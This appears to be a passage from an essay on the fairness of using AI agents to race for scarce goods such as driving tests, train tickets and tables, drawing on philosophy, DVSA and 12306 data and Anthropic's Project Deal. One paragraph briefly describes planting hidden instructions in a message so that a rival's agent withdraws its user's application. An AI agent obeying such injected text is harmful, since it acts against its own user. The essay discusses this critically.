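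In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas thought that a merchant who sells at the going price does no injustice by keeping quiet about what will happen later, though it would be more virtuous to tell the buyer.

In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a real case of the same kind, the buyer knew more than the seller. In February 1815, New Orleans had not yet heard that the war between Britain and the United States was over. Early one Sunday, the merchant Hector Organ learned of the peace from a man whose brother had just brought the news from the British fleet. Soon after sunrise, Organ agreed to buy a large quantity of tobacco from Laidlaw & Co. Their agent asked him whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ seems to have said nothing about the peace. A handbill announced it at eight o'clock, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50%.

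Chief Justice John Marshall held that a buyer need not share such news "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". He added that neither side may do anything to mislead the other, and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so. Organ's advantage was partly speed, since everyone would have the news within hours. But the means of getting it early were probably not equally accessible, because one had to know somebody who had been with the fleet.

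### Search and breach

In "Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts" (1978), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave a reason for letting people keep some knowledge to themselves. He distinguished information people acquire deliberately, at some cost, from information they come across by chance. If a geologist who has spent years looking for copper had to tell a farmer about the copper under a field before buying the land, nobody would pay for the search. Someone who overhears the same fact on a train has no such expense to recover.

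The economist Jack Hirshleifer had shown in 1971 that this argument has limits. Searchers sometimes discover things that would otherwise stay unknown, such as the copper. At other times they only learn early what everyone is about to learn, which can enrich them without enriching society. Organ's news was of the second kind, as is nearly all the news that traders race to use.

For scarce goods, it is more useful to distinguish knowledge found by searching sources that rivals could also lawfully use from knowledge obtained through a break-in or a betrayed confidence. Suppose a theatre mentions on an obscure page of its website that returned tickets go on sale on Tuesdays at 10:15. Hana's AI agent reads the websites of all the city's theatres every night, finds the notice and buys her a ticket. Marcus, who has loved this theatre for years, never saw the notice. Hana's search has little social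 value, because somebody would have bought the ticket anyway. But she has not wronged Marcus, because he could have learned about the sale by reading that one page, even though no person could read as much as her agent does.

Suppose the theatre releases the tickets at a secret time that changes every week, so that people who can't spend the day watching a screen have a fair chance. A box-office clerk tells Hana that this week's time is 2:40, and she tells her agent to be ready. The clerk has betrayed the theatre. Hana has also wronged the other buyers, because the secrecy was meant to protect their chances, as was the ban on agents in the console sale.

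If the theatre kept the time secret just to create excitement, only the theatre would have a complaint under the misappropriation theory. Brudney would still side with the other buyers, since they had no lawful way to learn the time. He seems right about this case, because anyone who waits for a surprise release reasonably assumes that the others are waiting too, and Hana, unlike the developer, did not create the information she used.

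Hana's agent might also find the time without her help. If the clerk had posted it on a public forum, any buyer could have read it, and using it would be much closer to search. But if the agent got it from a private chat, Hana would be benefiting from a breach of confidence without knowing it. Under American law, people who receive tips are liable only if they knew or should have known that the source had betrayed a confidence, and Hana has a similar excuse until she learns where the time came from.

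Search can also go too far without betraying anyone. Suppose the theatre numbers its sales pages, and Hana's agent guesses the address of next week's page and buys tickets before the sale opens. The theatre announced an opening time for everybody, so an agent that can see the sale hasn't started is taking tickets that other people were told they could still try for. This is true even though the agent didn't get past a password and anyone could have guessed the address.

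### Did anyone else agree to race?

Firms that race on stock exchanges come close to the ideal that the consent account requires. They know the rules, chose the business, and can leave it. They also race so often that no single loss matters much. A firm that loses a £2 race in one share can enter another race about a minute later, and the shares are interchangeable.

Not even everyone in the market has given that consent. Most people whose pension funds pay slightly wider spreads have never heard of latency arbitrage. The best justification to offer them is that electronic trading has made investing much cheaper overall and that the races cost them very little, but this appeals to benefits rather than consent.

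Someone who wants a table or a ticket is even less like a professional trader. They may enter one such race a year, against rivals they know nothing about, for an evening that has no exact substitute, and they can't make up the loss in the next minute. A user therefore can't justify racing them on the grounds that traders race all the time without complaint, because traders accepted those races from a very different position. The comparison works better for two ticket brokers, who have both chosen to race for a living. It also works for two people who each knowingly send an agent, provided that neither agent has a large advantage that the other's user couldn't have expected.

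Sellers could copy the batch auction from financial markets more easily than they could copy the participants' consent. A restaurant with fixed prices can't let diners outbid one another, but it could treat all requests from the first ten minutes as simultaneous and draw lots among them. An agent that applied in a fifth of a second would then have the same chance as a person who took nine minutes. If the restaurant also released cancelled tables in batches at set times, nobody would gain by checking the page all night. Like other lotteries, this one would need to limit each person to one entry.

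## Automation at scale: driving tests and train tickets

A restaurant that draws lots for its tables mostly spares its customers a nuisance, but more is at stake when a public service gives appointments to whoever clicks first. Learner drivers in Great Britain can take their practical test only with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which releases most of its appointments online at 6 a.m. on Mondays. Learners have been competing with bots for those appointments, and Chinese passengers have faced similar competition for train seats. When thousands of people automate their applications, each may take very little from any particular rival, so it is harder to say what any one of them does wrong.

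### A £62 test for £500

The average wait for a driving test rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The office thinks this average is a poor guide to how long people wait. The average measures how far ahead a learner must look to find a week in which at least 10% of appointments are free. It cannot exceed 24 weeks because nobody can book further ahead than that, and 70% of permanent test centres had reached that maximum.

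Two kinds of business grew out of the shortage. Cancellation finders use bots to search the booking site and alert a learner when a suitable appointment appears. Resellers book appointments under other learners' licence numbers, sometimes without those learners' knowledge. A customer books any available appointment, however distant, and the reseller swaps it for a better one. Instructors, driving schools and other businesses swapped 39,000 tests between learners in 2019 and 327,000 in 2024, although presumably instructors made some of those swaps to give an appointment to whichever pupil was ready.

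The official weekday fee for a driving test is £62, but some learners paid a reseller up to £500. When DVSA asked for evidence in December 2024, 31% of those who answered a question about resellers said they had used one. Respondents chose to take part and included parents and instructors, so the share among all learners may be lower. Traffic to the booking site is better evidence of automation. It rose from about 10 million requests a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day in September 2025. When DVSA introduced an important new defence, bot developers got round it within a day.

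The shortage arose because DVSA lost about 1.1 million tests to the pandemic, demand then rose, and by September 2025 the agency had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021. Bots did not cause it, since they can change who takes a test but not how many tests examiners can give. Nobody can say how many learners the bots displaced, because DVSA cannot tell automated bookings from human ones.

Even without software, learners made it harder for one another to get a test, because many booked wherever they could find a space and hoped to move the test later. In September 2025, people with a test booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres from the test centre. Some were probably students living away from home, but others were holding appointments they never meant to use there.

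The government tightened the rules in 2026. Since March 31, learners have been able to change a booking only twice, down from six times. Since May 12, only the learner may book, and since June 9, a learner can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the original one (*Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*). Booking for someone else is now illegal. DVSA's terms also forbid any automated search of the site, and the agency has suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers after detecting unusual activity, according to DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*.

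A friend may still help a learner driver book a test, as long as the learner is present. An AI agent that fills in the form while its user watches seems much like that friend, though the rules do not mention AI agents. An agent that searches for cancellations all night plainly breaks the ban on automated searching.

That ban protects buyers as well as the website. In DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Beverley Warmington, said the changes should make the process fairer and free up appointments for learners who are ready. A learner who breaks the ban to get an earlier test therefore owes something to the other learners as well as to DVSA.

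LBC's *Clampdown on bots buying driving tests* reports that the average wait had risen to 22.4 weeks by April 6, before most of the rules took effect. Auto Express' *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* reports that it had fallen to 19.6 weeks by the autumn. The rules may have helped, but DVSA had also carried out 16% more tests than in the previous year. Enforcement has also hurt honest applicants. Carly Brookfield of the Driving Instructors Association told Auto Express that the system was suspending genuine learners because of the phone they used or how quickly they moved through the site.

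### Paying to jump a free waiting list

Passengers took more than 4.6 billion trips on China's railways in 2025. The only official online ticket seller is 12306, a website and app, but many people buy through commercial platforms, some of which charge extra for "acceleration packages" that supposedly improve the odds of getting a ticket.

Regulators summoned the platforms three times in 2026:

- In February, Beijing's market regulator told twelve of them to stop suggesting that customers could pay for priority, according to TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms, targets paid priority purchase claims* (2026).
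- In April, the national internet and railway regulators warned seven platforms not to use programs for large-scale, high-frequency ticket-grabbing that interferes with 12306 (Reuters' *China warns online travel platforms against automated train ticket programmes* (2026)).
- In June, the national market regulator joined them in summoning seven platforms over misleading offers of help with the waiting list and misuse of personal data (新华网's *7家涉火车票销售第三方平台被约谈* (2026)).

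MLex's *China summons online-travel platforms, warns against ticket-grabbing bots* (2026) notes that the regulators' April warning relied on rules about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. That warning was mainly meant to protect the booking system, while the other two were meant to protect the platforms' customers. None of the three was mainly meant to protect passengers who lost a seat to a bot.

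Those passengers do appear in a CNBC report of June 27, which ChinaTechNews' *How ticket bots are changing concert and train ticket sales* (2026) summarises. It said that bots had distorted access to train tickets as well as concerts, and that experts thought enforcement alone would not solve the problem. China Railway's own figures suggest how much automation it faces. By September 19, it had moved 7.117 million transactions for the autumn holidays into a slow queue and refused to issue 1.331 million tickets, according to 每日经济新闻's *铁路12306持续识别遏制恶意抢票行为 维护公平售票环境* (2026). Its software judged these transactions abnormal, but some may have been honest.

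It is less clear that people who paid for acceleration took seats from anyone. China Railway says the acceleration packages do nothing. One passenger paid 55 yuan for the most expensive package and got no ticket, according to IT之家's *中国铁路：所有第三方平台自身不产生任何“票源”，其“抢票”行为的尽头都是 12306*. When a train sells out, anybody can join a free waiting list, and 12306 offers returned seats to the people on it in the order they joined, so a bot that checks all night finds none. If this is right, the platforms mostly wronged their own customers, by charging them for a place in a free queue.

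China Railway has an interest in steering passengers to its own site, though, and it would have had less reason to slow down seven million transactions if automation never worked. Speed could still matter when tickets first go on sale, before there is a waiting list. *誆稱「候補幫搶」 中國大陸火車票銷售第三方平台被約談* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that some platforms also reserve seats automatically, then cancel and release them. Other passengers can't buy a seat while a platform is holding it.

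### Ten slots and a hundred applicants

A simple model shows what happens as automation spreads. Suppose that 100 learners want 10 test slots, and that an agent always beats a person. If everyone books by hand, each has a 10% chance. If *k* of them have agents, and *k* is no more than ten, the agents take *k* slots. That leaves 10 − *k* slots for the other 100 − *k* learners, so each of those has a chance of

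(10 − *k*) / (100 − *k*).

Once more than ten learners have agents, the people booking by hand get nothing, and the agents' users compete with one another. If all *k* agents are equally good, each user has a 10/*k* chance of getting a test.

| Learners with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
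| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

When all 100 learners have agents, each is back to a 10% chance and has paid for an agent. Nobody gains by giving theirs up, because they would then have no chance of a slot. Suppose each learner would pay £400 above the fee for a slot. A 10% chance is then worth £40, so each would spend up to £40 on an agent to keep that chance. If they all did, they would spend £4,000, which is the entire value of the ten slots to the people who get them. Financial firms waste money on faster cables for much the same reason.

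Real agents are less reliable than these, and some are free to use. But even when they are free, DVSA still has to handle 50 million requests a day to give out the same number of tests.

### Does one agent make a difference?

The first learner to use an agent lowers each rival's chance from 10% to 9.1%. The learner might conclude that a drop of less than one percentage point hardly matters.

But there are 99 rivals, and their losses add up to 0.9 of a slot. Nine times out of ten, somebody misses out on a whole test because of the agent, though nobody can identify that person. The tenth time, the user would have got a slot anyway.

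Derek Parfit warned against this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics". One mistake is to ignore a small chance of affecting someone when an act imposes that chance on a great many people. Another is to ignore effects because they are small or imperceptible. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to give one victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Each torturer now presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks the torturers are obviously still acting wrongly, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

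An agent that takes a slot is easier to judge than the torturers, because a driving test can't be divided into imperceptible fractions. The agent's traffic is more like the torturers' case, because no other learner could notice its effect. If the agent checks the site as often as the venture capitalist's agent checked Resy, it makes 4,800 requests a day, or about one in every 10,000 that DVSA receives.

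The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that such acts matter because each has a small chance of triggering a large effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so each has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be killed, an expected harm of one chicken killed. Similarly, if DVSA's site fails at a certain level of traffic, each agent has a tiny chance of being the one that stops thousands of people from booking.

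Kagan thought that even apparently imperceptible harms must work like this. He argued that if a thousand turns of a switch take someone from comfort to agony, at least one turn must make a difference that the person can notice. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this does not follow, because there may be no sharp line between a tolerable pain and a slightly worse one for any single turn to cross. Similarly, a booking site may become slower and slower without any one request making it unusable. If no single request makes things worse for anybody, multiplying the chance of harm by its size gives a user no reason to hold back.

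In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, so she does not conclude that users may do as they like. A learner who checks the site by hand helps keep it usable, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will do so.

We can reject the excuse that one agent hardly matters without settling this dispute. Even if the agent's traffic harms no one, the agent will probably take a slot from someone. That alone doesn't make the user's act wrong, because people who book by hand also take slots from others. As with extra lottery entries, the wrong must lie in how the user gets ahead.

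### What if everyone did that?

People often criticise someone who takes a small unfair advantage by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this test in 1785, when he held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A person who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails the test, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and they would no longer secure a loan.

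The principle "I will use an agent to get ahead of the other learners" seems to fail in the same way, because if all 100 learners follow it, nobody gets ahead.

The test also seems to condemn harmless plans. Someone who plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty would find them full if everyone did the same. A learner who sets an alarm for 5:55 on Monday would gain nothing if all the other learners did too. Neither of them wrongs anybody, so a plan is not wrong merely because it works only while it is uncommon.

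It matters why other people aren't doing the same. The tennis player's neighbours are off the courts because they are at church or in bed, not because they have accepted a limit on when they may play. But some learners don't use an agent because DVSA forbids it, and a user who sends one anyway takes advantage of their restraint. Asking "What if everyone did that?" helps us notice this, but the fair-play account better explains why it is wrong. It also explains why the answer may change if most people stop keeping to the limit.

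### When other people already have agents

A learner driver who fails to get a test slot month after month may feel entitled to break the rules too. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that someone who keeps to the rules when nobody else does only makes themselves prey to others. The fair-play account seems to support this, since it requires people to restrain themselves only for the sake of others who do the same.

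Whether this excuses an agent depends on who loses. Suppose that five of the 100 learners have agents, and Farah gets the sixth. Her chance of a slot rises from 5.3% to 100%. The other five still get their slots, so the whole loss falls on the 94 people who book by hand. Farah is more like someone who replaces her stolen bicycle by taking a stranger's than someone defending herself against the people who cheated.

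Now suppose that fifty learners already have agents. Farah has no chance if she books by hand, and an agent would give her a chance of about 20%. The 49 other people booking by hand lose nothing if she gets one, because they had no chance either. Only the other agents' users lose, and they are in a poor position to object. Farah still benefits from the 49 not using agents, since her chance would be only 10% if they did. They might fairly resent that, but their complaint is much weaker than that of someone who would otherwise have had her slot.

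The defence is therefore much stronger once booking by hand has become hopeless than while it still works for some people. It also requires that Farah have no fair alternative and take only what she needs. She may not use the agent to collect three appointments, or to hold one in a town where she doesn't intend to take the test.

Nothing suggests that booking a driving test by hand has become hopeless in Britain. The DVSA gave more than two million tests in the year to September 2026, and learners can still swap appointments directly on its site. Many can't get a test when they need one, but the shortage of examiners also contributed to this, so it doesn't show that agents are taking nearly all the slots. In China, a passenger who wants a returned train seat can join the free waiting list, so it is even harder to argue that an agent is necessary.

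Users also can't see how many of their rivals have agents, and they have a motive to overestimate the number. The overestimate becomes accurate if enough people get an agent because they suspect that everybody else has one.

### The developer's responsibility

Each user decides about one agent, but the developer decides how often all of its agents check the site and whether they obey a ban. Suppose 100,000 learners use the same assistant, and it checks for cancellations 4,800 times a day by default. The agents would together send 480 million requests a day, nearly ten times as many as DVSA received in September 2025. The developer could remove almost all of that traffic by changing one setting, so it can't claim that its choice makes no difference.

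The developer also knows more than its users do. A learner who asks for an earlier test may not know how often the agent checks for one, or that thousands of other people have made the same request. Ignorance can excuse the learner, but not the developer, which can measure both the checks and the requests.

The developer could check the site once for all its users. That would solve the traffic problem, but if thirty users wanted the same appointment, the developer would have to choose among them. It would then be running a private waiting list for a public service, and could sell the places at the front. Learners who don't use the assistant, including those who can't get a good one, would be no better off.

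Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that making each agent behave well on its own does not guarantee that a population of them will. They suggest that if the agents of well-resourced users keep monopolising appointment slots, the platform's operator could cap how many each may take or introduce priority queues. In the slot model, however, a cap of one test per learner would not be enough, because none of the ten agents takes more than one slot, yet together they leave none for the other 90 learners.

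A developer might answer that if its agents hold back, its customers will switch to a competitor's agents. This is Farah's defence again, but it is weaker for a company because there are far fewer developers than learners. Developers can more easily see what the others are doing, and a regulator can more easily make them all stop. China's regulators only had to summon seven companies. DVSA has asked Apple and Google to remove apps that break its rules, which is simpler than finding everyone who has installed one.

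This influence is growing. On September 30, 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance announced that its AI assistant Doubao could book train tickets when a user asks in ordinary language. Doubao does this partly through Gaotie Guanjia, one of the seven platforms that regulators had summoned in June (第一财经's *豆包支持一句话订机票火车票* (2026)). The announcement described ordinary bookings and did not mention ticket-grabbing. But if ByteDance decided that Doubao should keep trying until it found a seat, that decision would apply to all of Doubao's users.

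Users who know what their agents are doing are still responsible. Even if a developer is fully to blame for a bad default, a user who knowingly relies on it is no less to blame. The developer usually has more to answer for because its choice affects far more people.

### What the operator could change

In the model, agents matter only because the slots go to whoever is fastest. If DVSA drew lots among the 100 learners, each would have a 10% chance whether five of them had agents or all of them did, and nobody would need to buy an agent.

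A driving-test lottery would be easier to protect than a draw for shoes, because every learner has a licence number and DVSA could allow one entry for each. But the agency is not adding identity checks for now, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), so a reseller could enter with borrowed numbers. Banning test swaps would make those entries worthless to the reseller, but honest learners also use swaps. Neither a draw nor a race to book at six in the morning gives priority to someone who needs a licence for work. A draw might also make it harder for learners to plan their lessons.

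For cancelled tests, a waiting list like 12306's may be better. It rewards people for joining early, and some will join before they can drive. But nobody gains anything by checking the site. 12306 has also experimented with giving automation to everyone. In a trial that began in December 2024, passengers could fill in their details and pay in advance, and the system would submit the order for them (Beijing Municipal Government's *12306 China Railway Unveils New Features* (2024)). This resembles the last row of the table, except that passengers don't each have to buy an agent.

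DVSA has some excuse for moving slowly, because its booking system is almost 18 years old. The agency plans to replace it between 2026 and 2030 at a lifetime cost of £181 million. If the new system still gives tests to whoever clicks first, learners will have a stronger complaint against DVSA, which by then will have had the warning and the means to do better. Even a fair system would leave 90 of the 100 learners without a test, and only more examiners would help them.

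## Unequal agents: Anthropic's Project Deal

In the model of ten test slots, all agents were equally good. Real agents differ in quality, and some are free while others cost $100 a month. Two people may both send agents and follow the rules, yet one may lose because the other could afford a better agent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured what a better agent is worth in a small market. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which agents bought and sold Anthropic employees' belongings on their behalf.

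### Four markets and two models

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Anthropic then gave each of them a Claude agent with $100 to spend and instructions based on the interview. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

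Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed. They exchanged goods and money in only one market, where everybody had Opus, so nobody lost money because of Haiku.

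| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

These effects are large for such a small market. The average person took part in about 5.4 of the 186 deals the agents made in the real market, so two more is a substantial gain. The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets, in which the median price was $12. In the most striking case, the same seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when it used Haiku and $65 when it used Opus.

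The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also saw the results of all four markets side by side and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance.

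Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and at least one wanted his agent to seem nice. The price estimates may also be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. A bigger limit for questions about scarce goods is that Anthropic studied bargaining. A buyer with a weak agent usually paid a few dollars more but still got the item, whereas a diner who loses a race for a table goes without.

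Some agents competed for the same item. Opus got $65 for a lab-grown ruby, partly because several agents wanted it, while Haiku got $35 for the same stone. But Anthropic does not report how often an Opus agent bought something that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, so the two extra deals do not measure displacement.

### Does the stronger agent always win?

In an earlier benchmark, users of weaker agents also got worse deals. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They compared deals between two strong agents with deals in which one side was weak. Weak buyers paid about 2% more, while weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them received 14% less. The average payment was around $1.4 million, so these percentages mainly reflect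 the property in the sample.

Some weak agents made more serious mistakes than bargaining badly. One small model exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Several models also revealed the budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

A more capable model does not always get the larger share, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more. But when the three companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it was the seller.

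Liang and Xu also found that how patient the instructions told agents to be accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how they divided the gains. This may differ from Project Deal's result because Liang and Xu told both agents exactly how much they would lose by delaying, while the employees in Project Deal mostly described a negotiating style. Either way, a user who pays for the most capable model may not get the best negotiator.

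### What happens to people without an assistant

Agents may also affect people who don't have one. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which AI models played six rental companies, 200 renters and the assistants given to half the renters. The contracts included a refuelling charge, which a renter could avoid only by filling the tank, and a pre-selected extra, which an assistant could cancel online.

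Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when the companies kept their prices and fees unchanged. When the companies could respond, they lowered their fees but raised their daily rates, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that saving came from getting a car at all, because renters without assistants sometimes didn't finish booking and had to take taxis.

Huang and Xiao had expected people without assistants to pay for these savings through the higher rates. In a simpler version of the market, with pricing rules in place of AI models, they had paid $3.60 a day more. In the full simulation, the average increase was only $0.40, with a margin of error that included zero. The result depended on how the companies behaved. When a different family of AI models played all the roles and the companies charged low fees, people without assistants paid $4.70 a day less.

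Real renters may behave differently. The simulated ones read the terms on 82.5% of days, while in studies of real online shoppers, at most about 1% open them. More importantly, the renters who ended up without cars did so because they failed to finish booking, not because someone with an assistant took the last car. When supply is fixed, people without agents can do much worse, as in the slot model, where ten agents left the other 90 learners with no chance.

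### Losing to a better agent

Suppose a landlord offers one flat at a fixed rent to the first applicant who sends in all the right documents, and lets applicants use agents. Ruth pays $100 a month for her agent, which applies correctly in forty seconds. Ivan's free agent misreads a form and takes three minutes. Ruth gets the flat, and Ivan would have got it if she had used the same agent he did.

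On the rules account, Ivan has no complaint against Ruth, since she did what the landlord allowed. He has none on the fair-play account either, because he was limited by what he could afford, not by respect for a shared limit, so Ruth didn't take advantage of any restraint on his part. The consent account is less favourable to her, because Ivan needs somewhere to live and may not have known how much better her agent was. But this gives him a complaint only if she needed his acceptance to compete, and there was already reason to doubt that.

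Using a better agent is different from using an agent to attack someone else's. Anthropic warns that people may hide instructions in messages to make other people's agents act against their users. If Ruth's agent sent Ivan's a message that tricked it into withdrawing his application, she would win by something very like fraud. Ivan would have a complaint even if his agent should have detected the trick.

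It can also be wrong to hold someone to their agent's obvious mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a firm selling hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. An English court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have known it was a mistake. Similarly, a buyer who knows that a seller's agent has offered a $500 bicycle for $5 should not insist on having it. The $38 folding bike is different, because a low price for a broken bike doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

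### Lawyers, concierges and cheap help

People have long paid for better representatives. If a rich litigant wins because she hired a better lawyer, that may show the legal system is unfair, but we wouldn't usually say she wronged her opponent by hiring one. If neither the litigant nor a concierge's client wrongs the people they beat, it is hard to see why Ruth does.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, ask whether this tolerance should extend to AI agents. They describe three ways in which people's agents can be unequal:

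- **Availability** is whether a person can get an agent and is able to use it.
- **Quality** includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, and the other software it can use.
- **Quantity** is how many agents a person can run.

The advantage that matters most depends on the contest. Speed matters most when a restaurant releases its tables at noon, while reliability mattered most for Ivan's application. Access to other software can matter more than either, since a diner with a more capable agent may still lose to one whose agent Resy has approved. A person with many agents can also watch fifty restaurants at once, and limiting each person to one table does not prevent this.

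Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technology because one person can delegate work to many of them and they compete directly with one another. A human concierge can serve only so many clients, while a developer can sell the same excellent agent to a million people. This could make the inequality much larger, but it doesn't change what Ruth did, which was to use one agent to apply for one flat.

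The pattern may still be unjust. Suppose Ivan keeps losing flats, tickets and appointments to people who can afford better agents. Perhaps none of the winners has wronged him, yet he has a reasonable complaint about a society that gives out so many important things this way. Sharp and colleagues observe that the law is poorly suited to such cases, because the harm comes from accumulated disadvantages rather than a single clear wrong.

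Whether agents increase inequality overall also depends on what they replace. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is even more optimistic. It suggests that legal advice that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies in computing, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

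This argument is strong for someone who previously had no help. A nurse who works nights can't reload a booking page at noon, but a free agent can do it for her. Even if other people have better agents, she may have a better chance of getting a table than she did when tables went to people with free time or a concierge. In Project Deal, the people with Haiku got somewhat worse prices, but they still had an agent to sell their things for them.

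The comparison with phones works only if the best agents become cheap for everyone. Developers currently charge more for stronger models, and a rich user can also run more of them. A cheap agent also loses much of its value in a race against better ones. The nurse's free agent may find a table within a second, but the nurse still won't get it if someone else's agent finds it in half a second.

### A disadvantage that people cannot see

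The fairness ratings in Project Deal are a problem for anyone who would justify unequal agents by consent. Only Anthropic knew who had which model, so Haiku's users could not have accepted the disadvantage of a weaker one. For the same reason, it would be odd to blame Opus's users for taking advantage of their stronger model.

In an ordinary market, the developer is in the best position to measure how often its free agent loses to its paid one, and by how much. If it advertises the free agent as getting users the best available deal when its own tests show otherwise, it deceives those users. They have a complaint against the developer, but not against the people who beat them.

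A hidden disadvantage is also hard to correct, because people who don't know that their agent bargains badly won't know to switch to another, haggle in person or look for a shop with fixed prices. If no customers leave, the developer has less reason to improve the agent.

Clients often can't tell whether they have a good lawyer either, which is one reason lawyers need a licence and can be sued for negligence. Agents should be easier to check in one respect, because Anthropic could run the same market four times with the same people, while nobody can repeat a trial with a different lawyer. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and paid agents on standard sets of tasks. If developers had to publish the results, Ivan could at least find out what he was giving up by using the free one.

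Information alone would not help him much if he couldn't afford the better agent. If he applied anyway, that would not show that he accepted the contest as fair, since he still needs a home.

### A baseline agent for everyone

One remedy is to ensure everyone has a reasonably good agent. Krier compares this to providing public defenders for people who can't pay a lawyer, and suggests vouchers for agents or an equal allowance of computing power. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", in which access to an agent counts as a primary good, John Rawls's term for something people need whatever else they want from life.

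A baseline agent would help most with tasks where the result depends mainly on how well one's own agent works. It could find the free waiting list for a train, fill in a form correctly or cancel an unwanted charge. Many of the simulated car renters lost money just because they didn't finish booking, which any competent assistant could have done for them.

A baseline agent would help much less in a race. Suppose ten of the 100 learners have premium agents and the other 90 have a baseline agent that is always slightly slower. The premium agents take all ten slots, so the 90 are no better off than if they had no agents. Improving the baseline agent would help them only if it became as fast as the premium ones.

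Public money also has better uses than helping people book restaurant tables. Krier would reserve generous support for matters such as legal rights, health care and education rather than disputes over garage parking. The case for support is stronger when someone needs a driving test for work, but a better booking system would probably achieve more than giving every learner an agent.

### Matching agents of similar strength

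Another possibility, which Pattison and colleagues mention, is to certify agents' abilities so that each deals only with others of similar strength, like weight classes in boxing. This could work for bargaining. In the mixed markets of Project Deal, an Opus seller dealing with a Haiku buyer got an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Some of that gap may have come from differences between the items, but a rule that matched the models would have removed any part due to the weaker buyer.

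An agent's strength is hard to measure. Liang and Xu's results suggest that there may be no single ranking, because a model's performance depends on whether it is buying or selling and which model it faces. Users would also have a reason to make a strong agent look weak during certification, like a chess player who lowers their rating to play beginners.

Matching is even harder with scarce goods, because the organiser must decide how many goods each class of agent can compete for. If ten learners have strong agents and 90 have weak ones, the organiser could set aside one slot for the first group and nine for the second, which would give the average learner in each group a 10% chance. But a lottery would give every learner that chance, and nobody would have to test the agents.

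### Dworkin's auction and equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency. The idea comes from "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" (1981) by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide the resources of an uninhabited island equally. Giving everyone the same share of every resource would suit few of them, because they want different things. So each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody values for their own sake, and uses them to bid on the resources. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to bid again. The survivors end up with different goods, but the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to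 their own. Anyone who wanted another survivor's bundle could have bought it with the same number of shells.

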